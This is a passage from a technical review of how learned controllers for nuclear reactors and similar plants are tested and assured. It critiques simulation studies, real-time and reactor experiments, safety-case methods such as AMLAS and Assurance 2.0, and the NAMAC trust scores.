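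- The turbine exceeds its normal speed by no more than 5 per cent.

The learned controller passed every gate, while the conventional ones failed some in the most severe scenarios, but the simulated plant was much simpler than a real one. Ibrahim and Lim set the effects of fuel and coolant temperature on the chain reaction to zero and held the steam-side temperature constant. In their published equations, moving the turbine valve cannot change the reactor's power or temperature, so they tested control of the valve with a reactor model running beside it.

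The safety limit on grid frequency was also very loose. The simulated grid normally runs at 60 hertz, but frequency counted as unsafe only below 49 hertz. Many North American grids start disconnecting customers automatically at between 59.3 and 59.5 hertz. In a supplementary check at full power, the median lowest frequency was 58.956 hertz with the learned controller and 58.949 hertz with PID. These values differ by only 0.007 hertz, and both are well below the point at which those grids would start disconnecting customers. Ibrahim and Lim also say that the pass or fail outcomes in this check were the same for all the controllers, which is hard to reconcile with the failures in the main test.

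Several of the test scenarios had also appeared in training, so passing them is weak evidence that the controller can handle unfamiliar disturbances. Ibrahim and Lim ran each of the eight scenarios once, without random variation, and based all their licensing conclusions on those runs. Anyone with the same files should get the same result, which is useful to a reviewer, but the runs did not test what happens if a load step is slightly larger or comes a second later. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real disturbances, passing all eight would show only that the probability of failure is below 44 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence.

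*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) similarly criticizes researchers in the field for mostly reporting the tracking error on single runs instead of measuring how reliably a controller performs across many independent scenarios.

### Searching for rare failures

The simplest way to look for rare failures is to write stress scenarios from the hazard analysis. For the load-following controller that moves a rod, one scenario might combine a detector that reads low with a demand for more power. Engineers can explain why they included each scenario, but they will test only the combinations they have thought of.

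An adversarial search can find faults that push the plant close to or past a limit. A program varies the size, timing and order of the faults, measures how close each run came to a limit, and tries further variations on the worst runs. For example, a run that peaks at 104 per cent power and one that peaks at 101 both stay below a limit of 105, but the program would try variations on the first. The engineers have to restrict the search to disturbances that are physically possible.

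Ibrahim and Lim set all their test scenarios in advance, so although they call the scenarios adversarial, none adapted to the controller's weaknesses. They cite a better example of adversarial testing from research on self-driving cars, in which Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to expose a vehicle's rare failures.

Finding a failure by searching proves that the controller can fail, but not how often it will. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because the search method may be poor. The team can test the method by planting a known fault in a copy of the controller and seeing whether the same search finds it.

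Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure will happen. Testers run dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × sum over failed runs of (probability of the run's conditions in service / probability in the test)

Suppose a detector drifts in one disturbance in 1,000, and the controller fails in one in 100 of those. The probability of failure from this cause is one in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failures. If the testers make the detector drift in half of the runs, they can expect about 50 failures. They weight each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated probability is 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00001. Ordinary testing would take about five million runs to produce as many failures.

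The estimate depends on the assumed rate of detector drift. If detectors actually drift in one disturbance in 100, the risk is ten times the estimate. The estimate also covers only the cause of failure that the testers chose to emphasise. Even if all 5,000 runs with a healthy detector passed, they would support only a failure probability below about 0.0009 in such conditions, roughly 90 times the estimate. Importance sampling is therefore very good for measuring a known weakness but much less useful for ruling out unknown ones.

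Grid researchers have a public benchmark in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE began in 2019. Each entrant's program runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations and adjusting generators. Lines that stay overloaded disconnect, and a run ends early if the grid collapses. In one track of the 2020 competition, the simulation included an opponent that disconnected lines at times the program couldn't predict.

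Strong entries combined learning with ordinary engineering. Some took no action while every line was well below its limit, and simulated an action before taking it. All entrants used the same simulator and scenarios, so their results are easy to compare. But the scores combine operating costs with the cost of blackouts, so they don't show how each failed run ended, which a grid owner would want to know. The simulator also runs in five-minute steps, which leave out the first seconds after a fault, when voltage and frequency change fastest.

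### Running the controller in real time

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the controller runs on the type of computer the plant would use and exchanges signals with a simulated reactor in real time. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) describes a University of New Mexico test that came close to this. The test used a simulation of VSLLIM, a microreactor design that is cooled by liquid sodium and produces 1 to 10 megawatts of heat.

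Earlier in the project, the team had trained networks by supervised learning. The networks made highly accurate predictions but performed worse when they had to control the simulated reactor in real time, and the team dropped them. A likely reason is that a network tested on stored examples gets a correct input every time, however wrong its last output was. Once it controls a reactor, its mistakes affect its next inputs. An owner should therefore give little weight to accuracy on stored data.

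The team trained the replacement networks by reinforcement learning while they were connected to the simulator. During simulated start-ups, the networks placed the control rods within 1.6 per cent of the target positions. The team then installed them in a software version of a programmable logic controller, the rugged computer that industrial plants use for control. In that version, they placed the rods within 0.7 per cent of the targets. The team also ran tests at several power levels and with more heavily used fuel. Student researchers at Purdue University started up the simulated reactor remotely.

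El-Genk and Schriener compared the networks with a conventional controller performing the same start-up. Close agreement between the two shows that the networks can do a job that conventional control already does well. It is much weaker evidence of how they would handle sudden faults, because a start-up is planned. The test also did not cover faults in a physical controller, since both the controller and the reactor were software.

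Real-time tests matter because a controller can be sensitive to how often it acts. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (Agarwal, 2025) presented simulated tests of three controllers for PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor, to prepare for a hardware-in-the-loop demonstration on the reactor's digital control system. Two were predictive controllers, which choose actions by forecasting the results. One forecast with equations fitted to data and the other with a neural network. The table gives their mean squared tracking errors.

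| Time between actions | PID | Predictive, with fitted equations | Predictive, with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.000033 | 0.000108 | 0.000612 |
| 5 s | 0.000052 | 0.000120 | 2.090680 |
| 10 s | 0.000480 | 0.000144 | 0.001281 |
| 20 s | 0.000976 | 0.000637 | 0.000948 |

PID was the most accurate when the controllers acted every one or five seconds, and the fitted equations were more accurate at longer intervals. At five seconds, the neural network version's error was more than 1,000 times its error at any other interval. Agarwal does not explain the jump, which a team that tested only at one and ten seconds would have missed.

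### MIT's subcritical pile

In *Demonstrating Autonomous Control Framework Using Graphite Exponential Pile*, Phillips, Yu and colleagues (2022) used a subcritical pile, which contains nuclear fuel but can't sustain a chain reaction by itself. The pile, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a stack of graphite and natural uranium, roughly 2.3 metres along each side, with a separate neutron source.

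The experimenters moved one neutron-absorbing rod without telling the control system its new position. A neural network estimated the position to within about 4 centimetres, using readings from a detector that travelled through the pile. The system then moved a second rod to the mirror-image position, which made the pattern of neutrons symmetrical again to within just over 1 per cent.

A simulated version of the system did better, because the simulation had no uncertainty about the pile's geometry and materials or the positions of its rods and detector. The gap is a measure of what simulation leaves out. The team also fed the system faulty detector signals. The best filter rejected 95 per cent of them, so the controller would still need to tolerate some bad readings.

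The pile is safe to experiment on because its multiplication factor is only about 0.8. Each neutron leads on average to 0.8 neutrons in the next generation, so one neutron from the source produces a total of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 neutrons

If a rod movement raises the factor to 0.81, the total settles at about 5.3. In a working reactor, the factor is 1 when power is steady. If a controller holds it even slightly above 1, power keeps rising until something stops it. Phillips and colleagues therefore showed that a network can interpret real neutron measurements and move real rods, but not that it can keep a reactor's power under control.

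### The PUR-1 experiment

PUR-1 does have a self-sustaining chain reaction. In an experiment that Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2026, researchers from Idaho, Illinois and Purdue linked computers in Idaho, a Microsoft cloud centre in Virginia and the reactor in Indiana. They first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model intended to reduce small fluctuations in power. Nobody on site moved a control rod by hand.

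The learned model helped decide how to move one auxiliary rod, almost certainly the one described in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026). That rod is part of a separate test rig in the reactor pool and contains foils of indium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Measurements leave the reactor's own control system through a one-way link, and commands from the digital twin can reach only the rig. The model therefore could not move PUR-1's three main control rods, and the reactor's safety systems kept final authority throughout.

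The announcement doesn't report how steady the power was, how long the model ran, or whether it did better than the ordinary loop. The closest technical account, Theos and colleagues' paper, doesn't cover the July run. It lists reinforcement learning among the methods available for the auxiliary rod, but shows results only for PID and predictive control.

In the paper, the digital twin's predicted power differed from the reactor's measured power by 9.2 per cent on average over two cycles of start-up, operation at up to 65 per cent power and shutdown. A controller can correct for such an error by measuring the real power, but a forecast that inaccurate couldn't establish in advance that power will stay below 105 per cent.

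Theos and colleagues also measured delays that a simulation might omit. The twin has to keep up with a one-second cycle, and encrypted communication took about 0.39 seconds of it. The models that estimate power and the state of the chain reaction finished in the remaining 0.61 seconds. The three-dimensional display of neutrons sometimes took longer, so it could show an operator out-of-date information.

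PUR-1 is a poor guide to how a power plant behaves because it produces so little heat. Its output would run about ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). A large power reactor produces several hundred thousand times as much. The water near the top of PUR-1's pool warmed by only about 0.2°C an hour in measurements that Theos and colleagues used to check their model.

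In a power reactor, changes in fuel and coolant temperature affect the chain reaction within seconds. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up after power falls and makes the reactor harder to control for hours. Both effects are very small in PUR-1, which also has no turbine and needs no pumps to cool its core. The experiment is good evidence that a learned model can help adjust a real chain reaction over a long-distance link, but it is very weak evidence about load following in a power plant.

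The Purdue group has also designed a system with more freedom to choose its actions. In the version that Chatzidakis (2026) presented, written rules limit the possible actions and a neural network forecasts the result of each. The system rejects any action whose forecast breaks a safety limit and takes the highest-scoring one that remains. The safety checks are therefore reliable only if the forecasts are accurate.

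### Restricted operation

When a new controller is first installed at a working plant, the plant's owner can run the controller in shadow mode, recording its commands without carrying them out. This is safe, but it has the same weakness as testing on stored data, because the plant responds to the existing controller, not the new one.

The next step is to give the learned controller a small amount of authority. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* describes one way to do this in a nuclear plant. The existing PID loop stays in place, and the learned controller adds a signal to it during difficult changes in output. If the owner limits the size of that signal, the PID loop can correct many of the learned controller's mistakes.

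Researchers have used learned controllers on working fusion experiments, where the plasma lasts only a short time. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) directly compares one with PID. In each of seven plasma discharges, PID controlled the plasma's height for 100 milliseconds and the learned controller took over for the next 100. Both kept the average error to a few millimetres, and the learned controller used less voltage.

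Comparing PID with the learned controller within one discharge removes the effect of differences between discharges. But PID always went first, so the plasma may have been easier to control by the time the learned controller took over. Running the learned controller first in half of the discharges could rule this out. The comparison also covers only 0.7 seconds of learned control in total.

A companion study on the same machine, *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026), used the learned controller only for the plasma's current and horizontal position. A fast PID loop kept control of the height because the learned controller's delays were too long. A similar division makes sense for a reactor, where an owner could leave the fastest loops to conventional control and use learning where a late command does less harm.

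Data-centre cooling has gone further, from advice to routine control. In 2016 Google and the AI company DeepMind used a learned system to recommend cooling settings to operators, and by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose settings that it predicted would save energy within safety limits. The local control system checked these settings before applying them, and operators could take over at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12 to about 30 per cent over several months. In 2022 DeepMind reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from trials at two other commercial sites.

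These results show that a learned controller can do useful work in a real facility for months. But mistakes in cooling are relatively easy to correct, because temperatures usually change over minutes and conventional controls can take over. The published figures also measure energy saved, so a reactor owner can't use them to judge how often the system proposed something dangerous.

### Reporting results that others can repeat

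To repeat a simulated test, another team needs the trained weights, the simulator with all its settings, the scenarios and any random seeds. Ibrahim and Lim describe such a package for public release, but according to their data statement, the code, weights and raw results are available only on request. El-Genk and Schriener label their networks by training case and model number, so a reviewer can at least ask for the exact network used for each graph.

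The team should set the pass criteria before testing, as Ibrahim and Lim did, and report how many networks it trained and the result of every run, including those that crashed. If a team trains 20 poor networks, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the team reports only a network that passed, readers will think the method works. The final test should therefore use scenarios that played no part in training the networks or choosing among them.

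Nobody can repeat a test on real equipment exactly, but the team that runs one can publish time-stamped sensor readings, commands and rod positions, along with every intervention by an operator or safety system. Others can then feed the readings to the same network to check that it produces the same commands, and run those commands through their own simulator to see whether it predicts the measured power.

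## Combining the evidence into one case

By this stage, the owner of the load-following controller has a gap analysis, a graded simulator, proofs about single rod commands, a safeguard, and logs from thousands of simulated disturbances. No single item justifies running the plant unattended, and the owner can't simply add them up, because a proof and a test log have no common unit. Some engineers link the items in a written argument, while others grade them and combine the grades into a score.

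### A case for the load-following controller

*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) traces British safety cases to the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Offshore operators have since had to submit a case showing that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. Most regulated industries in the UK now use safety cases. Engineers often write them as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something people have measured or checked, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

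For the load-following controller, the owner could start from the accident rate chosen earlier. The top claim is that, between half and full output, the controller causes less than one unprotected power surge per 100,000 years. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Most serious doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The controller and its safeguard cause at most one demand on the protection system in ten years | 46 simulated plant-years without a demand, proofs that the network never gives certain unsafe commands, analysis of the safeguard | The real reactor may respond differently from the simulator |
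| 2. The protection system fails on at most one in 10,000 ordinary demands | The plant's existing reliability analysis | The analysis may omit a shared software fault |
| 3. It is just as reliable against surges caused by this controller | Separate detectors and processors, and a safety analysis that includes long series of small rod movements | One calibration mistake could affect every detector |
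| 4. The plant stays within the operating envelope | Operating records and run-time checks | New fuel may change how the core responds |

If all four claims are true, the top claim follows by multiplication:

0.1 demands per year × 0.0001 failures per demand = 0.00001 unprotected surges per year

Claim 3 is easy to forget because the calculation has no number for it. Suppose the controller can make power creep up in a way that the protection system misses one time in 100. Claims 1 and 2 could still be true, but the plant could have an unprotected power rise once every 1,000 years.

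Stroud quotes an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, that distinguishes valid arguments from sound ones. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if the premises are also true. The argument above is valid, but it isn't sound if the simulator is badly wrong.

Stroud lists five kinds of step for building such arguments, and the owner needs all of them here. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, such as by turning "safe enough" into a rate per year. Calculation covers the multiplication above. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as by treating claim 1 separately for healthy and faulty detectors. Substitution replaces one object with an equivalent one, such as the reactor with its simulator. Evidence incorporation turns a test log into a statement that no demand occurred in 46 simulated years. Substitution needs the most support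 because it depends on the simulator checks described earlier.

UK nuclear practice also takes account of who produced the evidence. A justification for a computer-based system has two legs. In the first, production excellence, the supplier shows that it followed good practice, and the owner compensates for any gaps. In the second, people independent of the supplier check that the product is fit for purpose. According to EDF Energy slides that Stroud reproduces, nobody can claim credit for the same application of a technique in both legs. If the supplier's simulated tests support the first leg, the owner needs other tests or analysis for the second.

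Adelard argues that AI weakens both legs. Good practice in AI development is still changing quickly, and models are often so complex that independent assessors can only do black-box testing. The second problem is less serious for the load-following controller, whose network is small enough for an independent team to repeat the proofs with a different verifier.

### AMLAS and SACE

Claim 1 depends on a trained network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developed at the University of York, explains how to build the part of a case that concerns such a component. Its six stages run alongside development, and at the end of each, developers fill in a template for part of the argument.

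| AMLAS stage | What it covers | Example for the load-following controller |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The safety requirements that the component must meet | How often it may call on the protection system |
| Requirements | The same requirements in terms that developers can build and test | No withdrawal while the detectors disagree by more than two per cent |
| Data management | Whether the data suit the requirements | The simulator and its mix of disturbances |
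| Model learning | How developers trained and chose the model | The reward, and a log of every network trained |
| Model verification | Whether the finished model meets its requirements | Proofs, and tests on new scenarios |
| Deployment | Whether the model works within the real system | Tests on the plant's own type of computer |

Developers can go back to an earlier stage at any time. If a proof fails in the fifth stage, they may need to change the training data or even the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues also let them set less demanding requirements for the network if conventional equipment provides redundancy, so the owner can count that equipment in the safety case.

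A thorough case takes a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence. AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the plant's engineers have given that component the right safety requirements, so somebody has to defend this assumption elsewhere, along with claims 2 and 3.

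Hawkins and colleagues wrote their method mainly for supervised learning from a fixed data set. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for controllers that learn by trial and reward. Developers of such a controller usually have a simulator instead of a data set, so the third stage produces plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. Developers assess the simulator much as they would assess data, checking whether it reproduces the plant's behaviour, covers the whole operating envelope, and presents readings in the form the installed controller will receive. They also check whether the training plan makes the controller return to important states often enough.

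Reinforcement learning also changes the requirements. A developer can say whether an image classifier was right about one picture, but often can't say whether one control rod movement was safe without seeing what followed. Imrie and colleagues therefore expect the requirements for a reinforcement learning component to overlap with those for the whole system, and the overlap to grow as the component gets more control.

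They illustrate the method with a simulated wheeled vehicle that must reach its destination on at least 60 per cent of its missions. This example does not show whether the same steps can support a claim about one demand in ten years. Regulators have little relevant experience. ONR looked at AMLAS in its sandbox project, but both trial cases used supervised learning, where ONR thinks some of the assurance problems can be less demanding.

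Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), a companion method to AMLAS, covers the wider system. An owner can use it to justify the safety requirements that AMLAS takes as given. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method for a system that makes decisions without direct human control in complex but known surroundings. Analysts derive the safety requirements by studying the system in those surroundings, and they also have to consider what happens if it leaves them. For the reactor, this would mean deciding who or what takes over when the grid requires a change outside the envelope.

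### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

People who write a case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter method in which each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. A writer held to this standard can't leave claim 3 unstated, because the top claim doesn't follow without it.

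The method also requires stating doubts explicitly, as what it calls defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim is false, from an undercutting one, a reason to doubt the support for it. For example, a simulated run in which power exceeds 105 per cent would rebut the claim that power never exceeds that level. Finding that nobody has measured the strength of the real rod would undercut the same claim without showing it to be false.

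The owner must deal with every defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives three options: show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case to remove it, or accept it as a residual risk. For the unmeasured rod, the owner could measure its strength, prove the property for a range of strengths, or lower the power limit. The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, which Stroud explains as a state in which no credible doubt or new evidence could change the decision.

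A reviewer can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents counter-cases as a way to reduce confirmation bias. They are especially worth writing for a learned controller, because its developers may have looked at only the disturbances they trained it to handle.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim over its opposite. One common measure is

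strength = log₁₀ [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose a controller that is safe in the real plant has a 99 per cent chance of passing a simulated test. An unsafe one might still have a 90 per cent chance if the simulator contains the same error as the one used in training. The strength of a pass as evidence of safety, measured as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of these chances, is then only 0.04. If a test on real equipment gave a safe controller the same 99 per cent chance but an unsafe one only 10 per cent, a pass would have a strength of 1.0. It should therefore raise an assessor's confidence in the controller far more.

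The method's weak point is that nobody can prove the list of doubts is complete. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers reviewers a starting list drawn from published cases, but its value to users is still untested. Assurance 2.0 also does not specify how much confidence is enough, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds.

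A polished case can also hide that nobody understands the system. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that this risk grows as software generates more of the text, because reviewers may mistake fluent writing for their own grasp of the subject. He proposes that each person involved in the decision write a statement of what they understand that others can challenge. Similarly, an owner could ask the person who signs the case to explain, without notes, what would happen if a power detector read three points low.

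### Frameworks with several levels

Multilevel trustworthiness frameworks start from a list of qualities instead of a single claim. Assessors divide trustworthiness into attributes such as safety and security, divide those into narrower concerns, and look for evidence about each one. The lists vary. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) groups the qualities in the literature into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics, and how easily a regulator can examine the system. A US government framework for computer-controlled physical systems has five: reliability, safety, security, resilience and privacy. One scheme for smart grids, cited by Wang and colleagues, uses only availability, reliability and integrity.

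A long list of qualities makes it harder to overlook something, such as whether an attacker could alter the controller's weights. But Chance and colleagues point out that some qualities have no established standard or method of measurement, so assessors may grade them by opinion. Which qualities matter most also depends on the plant. Availability matters more for a grid voltage controller than for a reactor controller, because the reactor can shut down safely and the grid can't.

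Some newer work uses claims instead of scores. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, has a top-level claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within a defined scope without introducing unacceptable risks. The people responsible must have enough confidence in that claim and accept it.

### NAMAC's development score

Wang and colleagues used a multilevel assessment to produce a numerical result for NAMAC, the system of digital twins that recommends pump speeds to a reactor operator. They started with the five US attributes and added explainability, then set aside everything except safety. They divided safety into correctness (whether NAMAC gives the right recommendation) and performance (whether it gives one in time). They assumed that NAMAC always gives a recommendation in time, so they had to assess only correctness, which depends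 on the digital twins and the structure that connects them.

Four concerns determine the score for the twins. Assessors ask whether the requirements were appropriate and whether the data, training and assessment were adequate. They grade properties under these concerns and convert each grade to a degree of belief: 100 per cent for high, 70 for medium, 20 for low and zero for no evidence. Wang and colleagues chose these values by judgement.

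The tuning of the networks got a high grade because developers had optimised all the essential settings, such as the number of layers. The wider training plan got a medium grade. Developers had compared several kinds of network, but they had chosen the inputs by how well the networks performed rather than by studying how the inputs physically affect one another. Uncertainty in the twins and risk testing of the combined system both got low grades. The score for the data comes from the simulator grades described earlier.

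| Concern | Grades | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Two medium, two low | 0.45 | 40% | 0.180 |
| Training | One medium, one high | 0.85 | 30% | 0.255 |
| Assessment | Two low | 0.20 | 20% | 0.040 |
| Requirements | Assumed to be fully satisfied | 1.00 | 10% | 0.100 |
| Digital twins | | | | 0.575 |

The total of 0.575 is a recalculation from the published grades and weights, so nobody should quote it as Wang and colleagues' own result. They report a 70 per cent belief that NAMAC can give correct recommendations. The score rises to that level only because they assume that the system's structure is perfect. If the structure has a weight of 30 per cent, which is also an inference, then

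0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.575 = 0.7025

Wang and colleagues do the calculation with a Bayesian network, a diagram of claims in which each claim has a probability that depends on the claims feeding into it. Such networks can represent complicated relationships, but this one doesn't. Its rule is that the probability of a claim equals the combined weight of the supporting claims that are true. Averaging over all the possible combinations then gives

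belief in a claim = sum of (weight × belief in each supporting claim)

This is an ordinary weighted average, and anyone can check it with a pocket calculator.

### NAMAC's run-time score

Wang and colleagues calculated a second score for NAMAC in operation, which concerns the discrepancy checker. The checker compares the reactor's state with NAMAC's forecast and calls for a scram if they differ too much. This score uses a much stricter rule, under which NAMAC's recommendation counts as correct only if every check passes and every assumption behind the checks is true.

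| Assumption | Belief | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The limit for the directly measured quantity is right | 0.90 | Judgement |
| The limit for fuel temperature is right | 0.90 | Judgement |
| Working sensors measure correctly | 1.00 | Assumed |
| The fuel temperature estimate is trustworthy if it passes the coverage test | 0.99 | Evaluation data |
| The recent history of a second temperature is trustworthy if it passes | 0.99 | Evaluation data |
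| The recent history of fuel temperature is trustworthy if it passes | About 1.00 | Evaluation data |

When all the checks pass, the score is

0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.794

or about 79 per cent. If any check fails, it drops to zero. The score therefore can't warn an operator that a difference is approaching its limit, because it stays at 79 per cent until the limit is passed.

Wang and colleagues calculated the two history figures by testing groups of five estimates in a row, as the forecast uses, and counting the groups in which all five were right. They tested groups because a network that is right at one moment will probably be right at the next, so the errors are probably not independent. If they were independent, a 99 per cent chance for each estimate would give only a 95 per cent chance (0.99⁵) for all five.

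Multiplying the six beliefs treats the assumptions as independent, which is doubtful because both limits came from expert judgement. This makes little difference here, because the chance that all the assumptions are true must be between 78 and 90 per cent no matter how they are related. The lower bound is 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01), and the upper bound is the lowest single belief.

A more serious problem is that the 99 per cent figures depend on the mix of states in the evaluation. Suppose the coverage test passes 99 per cent of familiar states and 10 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If one state in ten is unfamiliar, about 99 per cent of the states that pass are familiar. If an accident makes half of all states unfamiliar, that figure falls to 91 per cent, so the belief is less reliable during an accident, when the operator most needs it.

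### Testing the scores

The development score has a flaw that matters for safety, because good work in one area makes up for missing work in another. Suppose nobody had ever compared the GOTHIC simulator with the real reactor, so that its validation grade fell from low to no evidence, but the developers had improved their training plan from medium to high. With the inferred weight for the structure, NAMAC's score would rise from 70 to 72 per cent.

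The weights contribute to this problem. Wang and colleagues gave data the largest weight because the networks depend on it, but they divided that weight among four properties and the training weight between only two. Each data property therefore counts for 10 per cent of the twins' score and each training property for 15. As a result, tuning the network counts for more than validating the simulator, even though data as a whole has more weight than training.

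More than half of the 70 per cent also comes from assumptions, because nobody assessed the structure, which contributes 30 points, or the requirements, which contribute seven. Wang and colleagues suggest using requirements engineering to check that requirements are appropriate, but acknowledge that NAMAC's developers had not explicitly used it. Under Wang and colleagues' own rule for missing evidence, the requirements grade would be zero and the total would be 63 per cent.

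The choice of rule for combining the grades matters even more than the choice of weights. If the overall score were that of the weakest property, NAMAC would score 20 per cent. If every graded property had to be satisfied, as in the run-time calculation, multiplying the beliefs would give about 0.05 per cent. That figure is far too pessimistic, because a low grade for uncertainty analysis doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of a wrong recommendation. But the same eight grades can produce 70, 20 or 0.05 per cent depending on the rule, and no evidence about the reactor determines which is right.

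Neither score is a failure rate. A 79 per cent belief could mean that NAMAC's advice is almost always right if the assumptions hold, and that there is a 21 per cent chance that one of them doesn't. It doesn't mean that NAMAC gives bad advice in one accident out of five. So an owner can't put the score into the accident frequency formula, or use it as the starting belief for conservative Bayesian inference, which needs confidence in a particular failure probability, such as one in 100,000.

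The two scores also can't be compared. The run-time score is higher, but it doesn't account for whether GOTHIC represents the reactor correctly. Wang and colleagues leave the links between the two assessments to future work.

They accept that the method involves subjective judgement but reply that it makes the judgement visible. This is a fair defence, because they published their grades and weights. A critic can therefore redo the calculation and find the problems above, which would be much harder if they had simply declared NAMAC trustworthy.

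Wang and colleagues' other reply is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects the result. For the development score, they tried a million random sets of grades. Training and tuning had the most influence, as expected from their 15 per cent weights. But NAMAC already did fairly well on both, so they recommend working first on the properties with low grades, including simulator validation. In the run-time assessment, they found that the two discrepancy limits deserved attention first. Raising the belief in each limit from 0.90 to 0.99 would lift the run-time score to 96 per cent.

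These priorities are sensible, but the sensitivity analysis can't show that the formula is right, because all million trials used the same averaging rule. The scores help developers decide what to fix next, but they give an owner no grounds for deciding that NAMAC is safe enough.

### The dispute over quantified confidence

In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found that supporters usually backed the methods with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a study of past systems. They showed that the methods could give implausible answers in other cases, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

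The criticism applies closely to NAMAC, because nobody has checked whether systems that score 70 per cent are safer than systems that score 50 per cent. That check would require many similar systems with known safety records, and learned reactor controllers have no such records.

Those who prefer to state confidence as a number also have a reasonable concern. Words such as "adequate" can hide large disagreements, and confidence in an argument with many steps can fall further than readers notice. If the load-following case rests on four independent claims and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all four are true is 81 per cent.

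*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and expects a qualitative approach in many situations, where engineers reduce each doubt until they no longer consider it significant. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* reports the view that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. Assurance 2.0 still uses numbers, such as the measure of evidence above, but the outcome doesn't depend on them alone.

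Numbers are more useful when they measure something people can observe. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) proposes measures of specific properties, such as a sensor's accuracy, and uses the uncertainty in each measure to express how confident people should be. For the load-following controller, a suitable measure is the number of demands on the protection system per year. People can check a forecast of that number against later experience, but no event could show whether NAMAC's score should have been 60 or 70 per cent.

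Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers should rely on the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems that they can assure by conventional means. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance of the learned component itself. They question the latter because traditional assurance of a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention has been shifting from using AI safely to making AI itself safe, and that it should shift back.

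The dependability perspective suits the load-following controller well. A conventional detector can measure reactor power, so neither the safeguard nor the protection system needs machine learning to recognise a surge. The perspective is harder to apply to NAMAC, whose checker relies on a neural network. The same difficulty arises with self-driving cars when a guard needs machine learning to detect other vehicles, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such cases need both perspectives.

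Even with good guards, the owner can't ignore the network, because claim 1 limits how often it may trigger the protection system. That claim is modest enough to test, and the owner can support it by counting those triggers instead of using a trust score. The case should also include some conditions that must be met regardless of how strong the other evidence is. For example, if nobody has compared the simulator with the reactor, the owner should reject the 46 simulated years as evidence for claim 1, however well the developers tuned the network.

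## Keeping the case valid once the controller is running

The case for the load-following controller describes the plant as it is when the owner signs the documents. After that, the fuel burns up, detectors drift, technicians replace pumps and rod drives, and the grid's demand for power changes. Any of these changes can make a claim in the case false, even though the network's weights are frozen.

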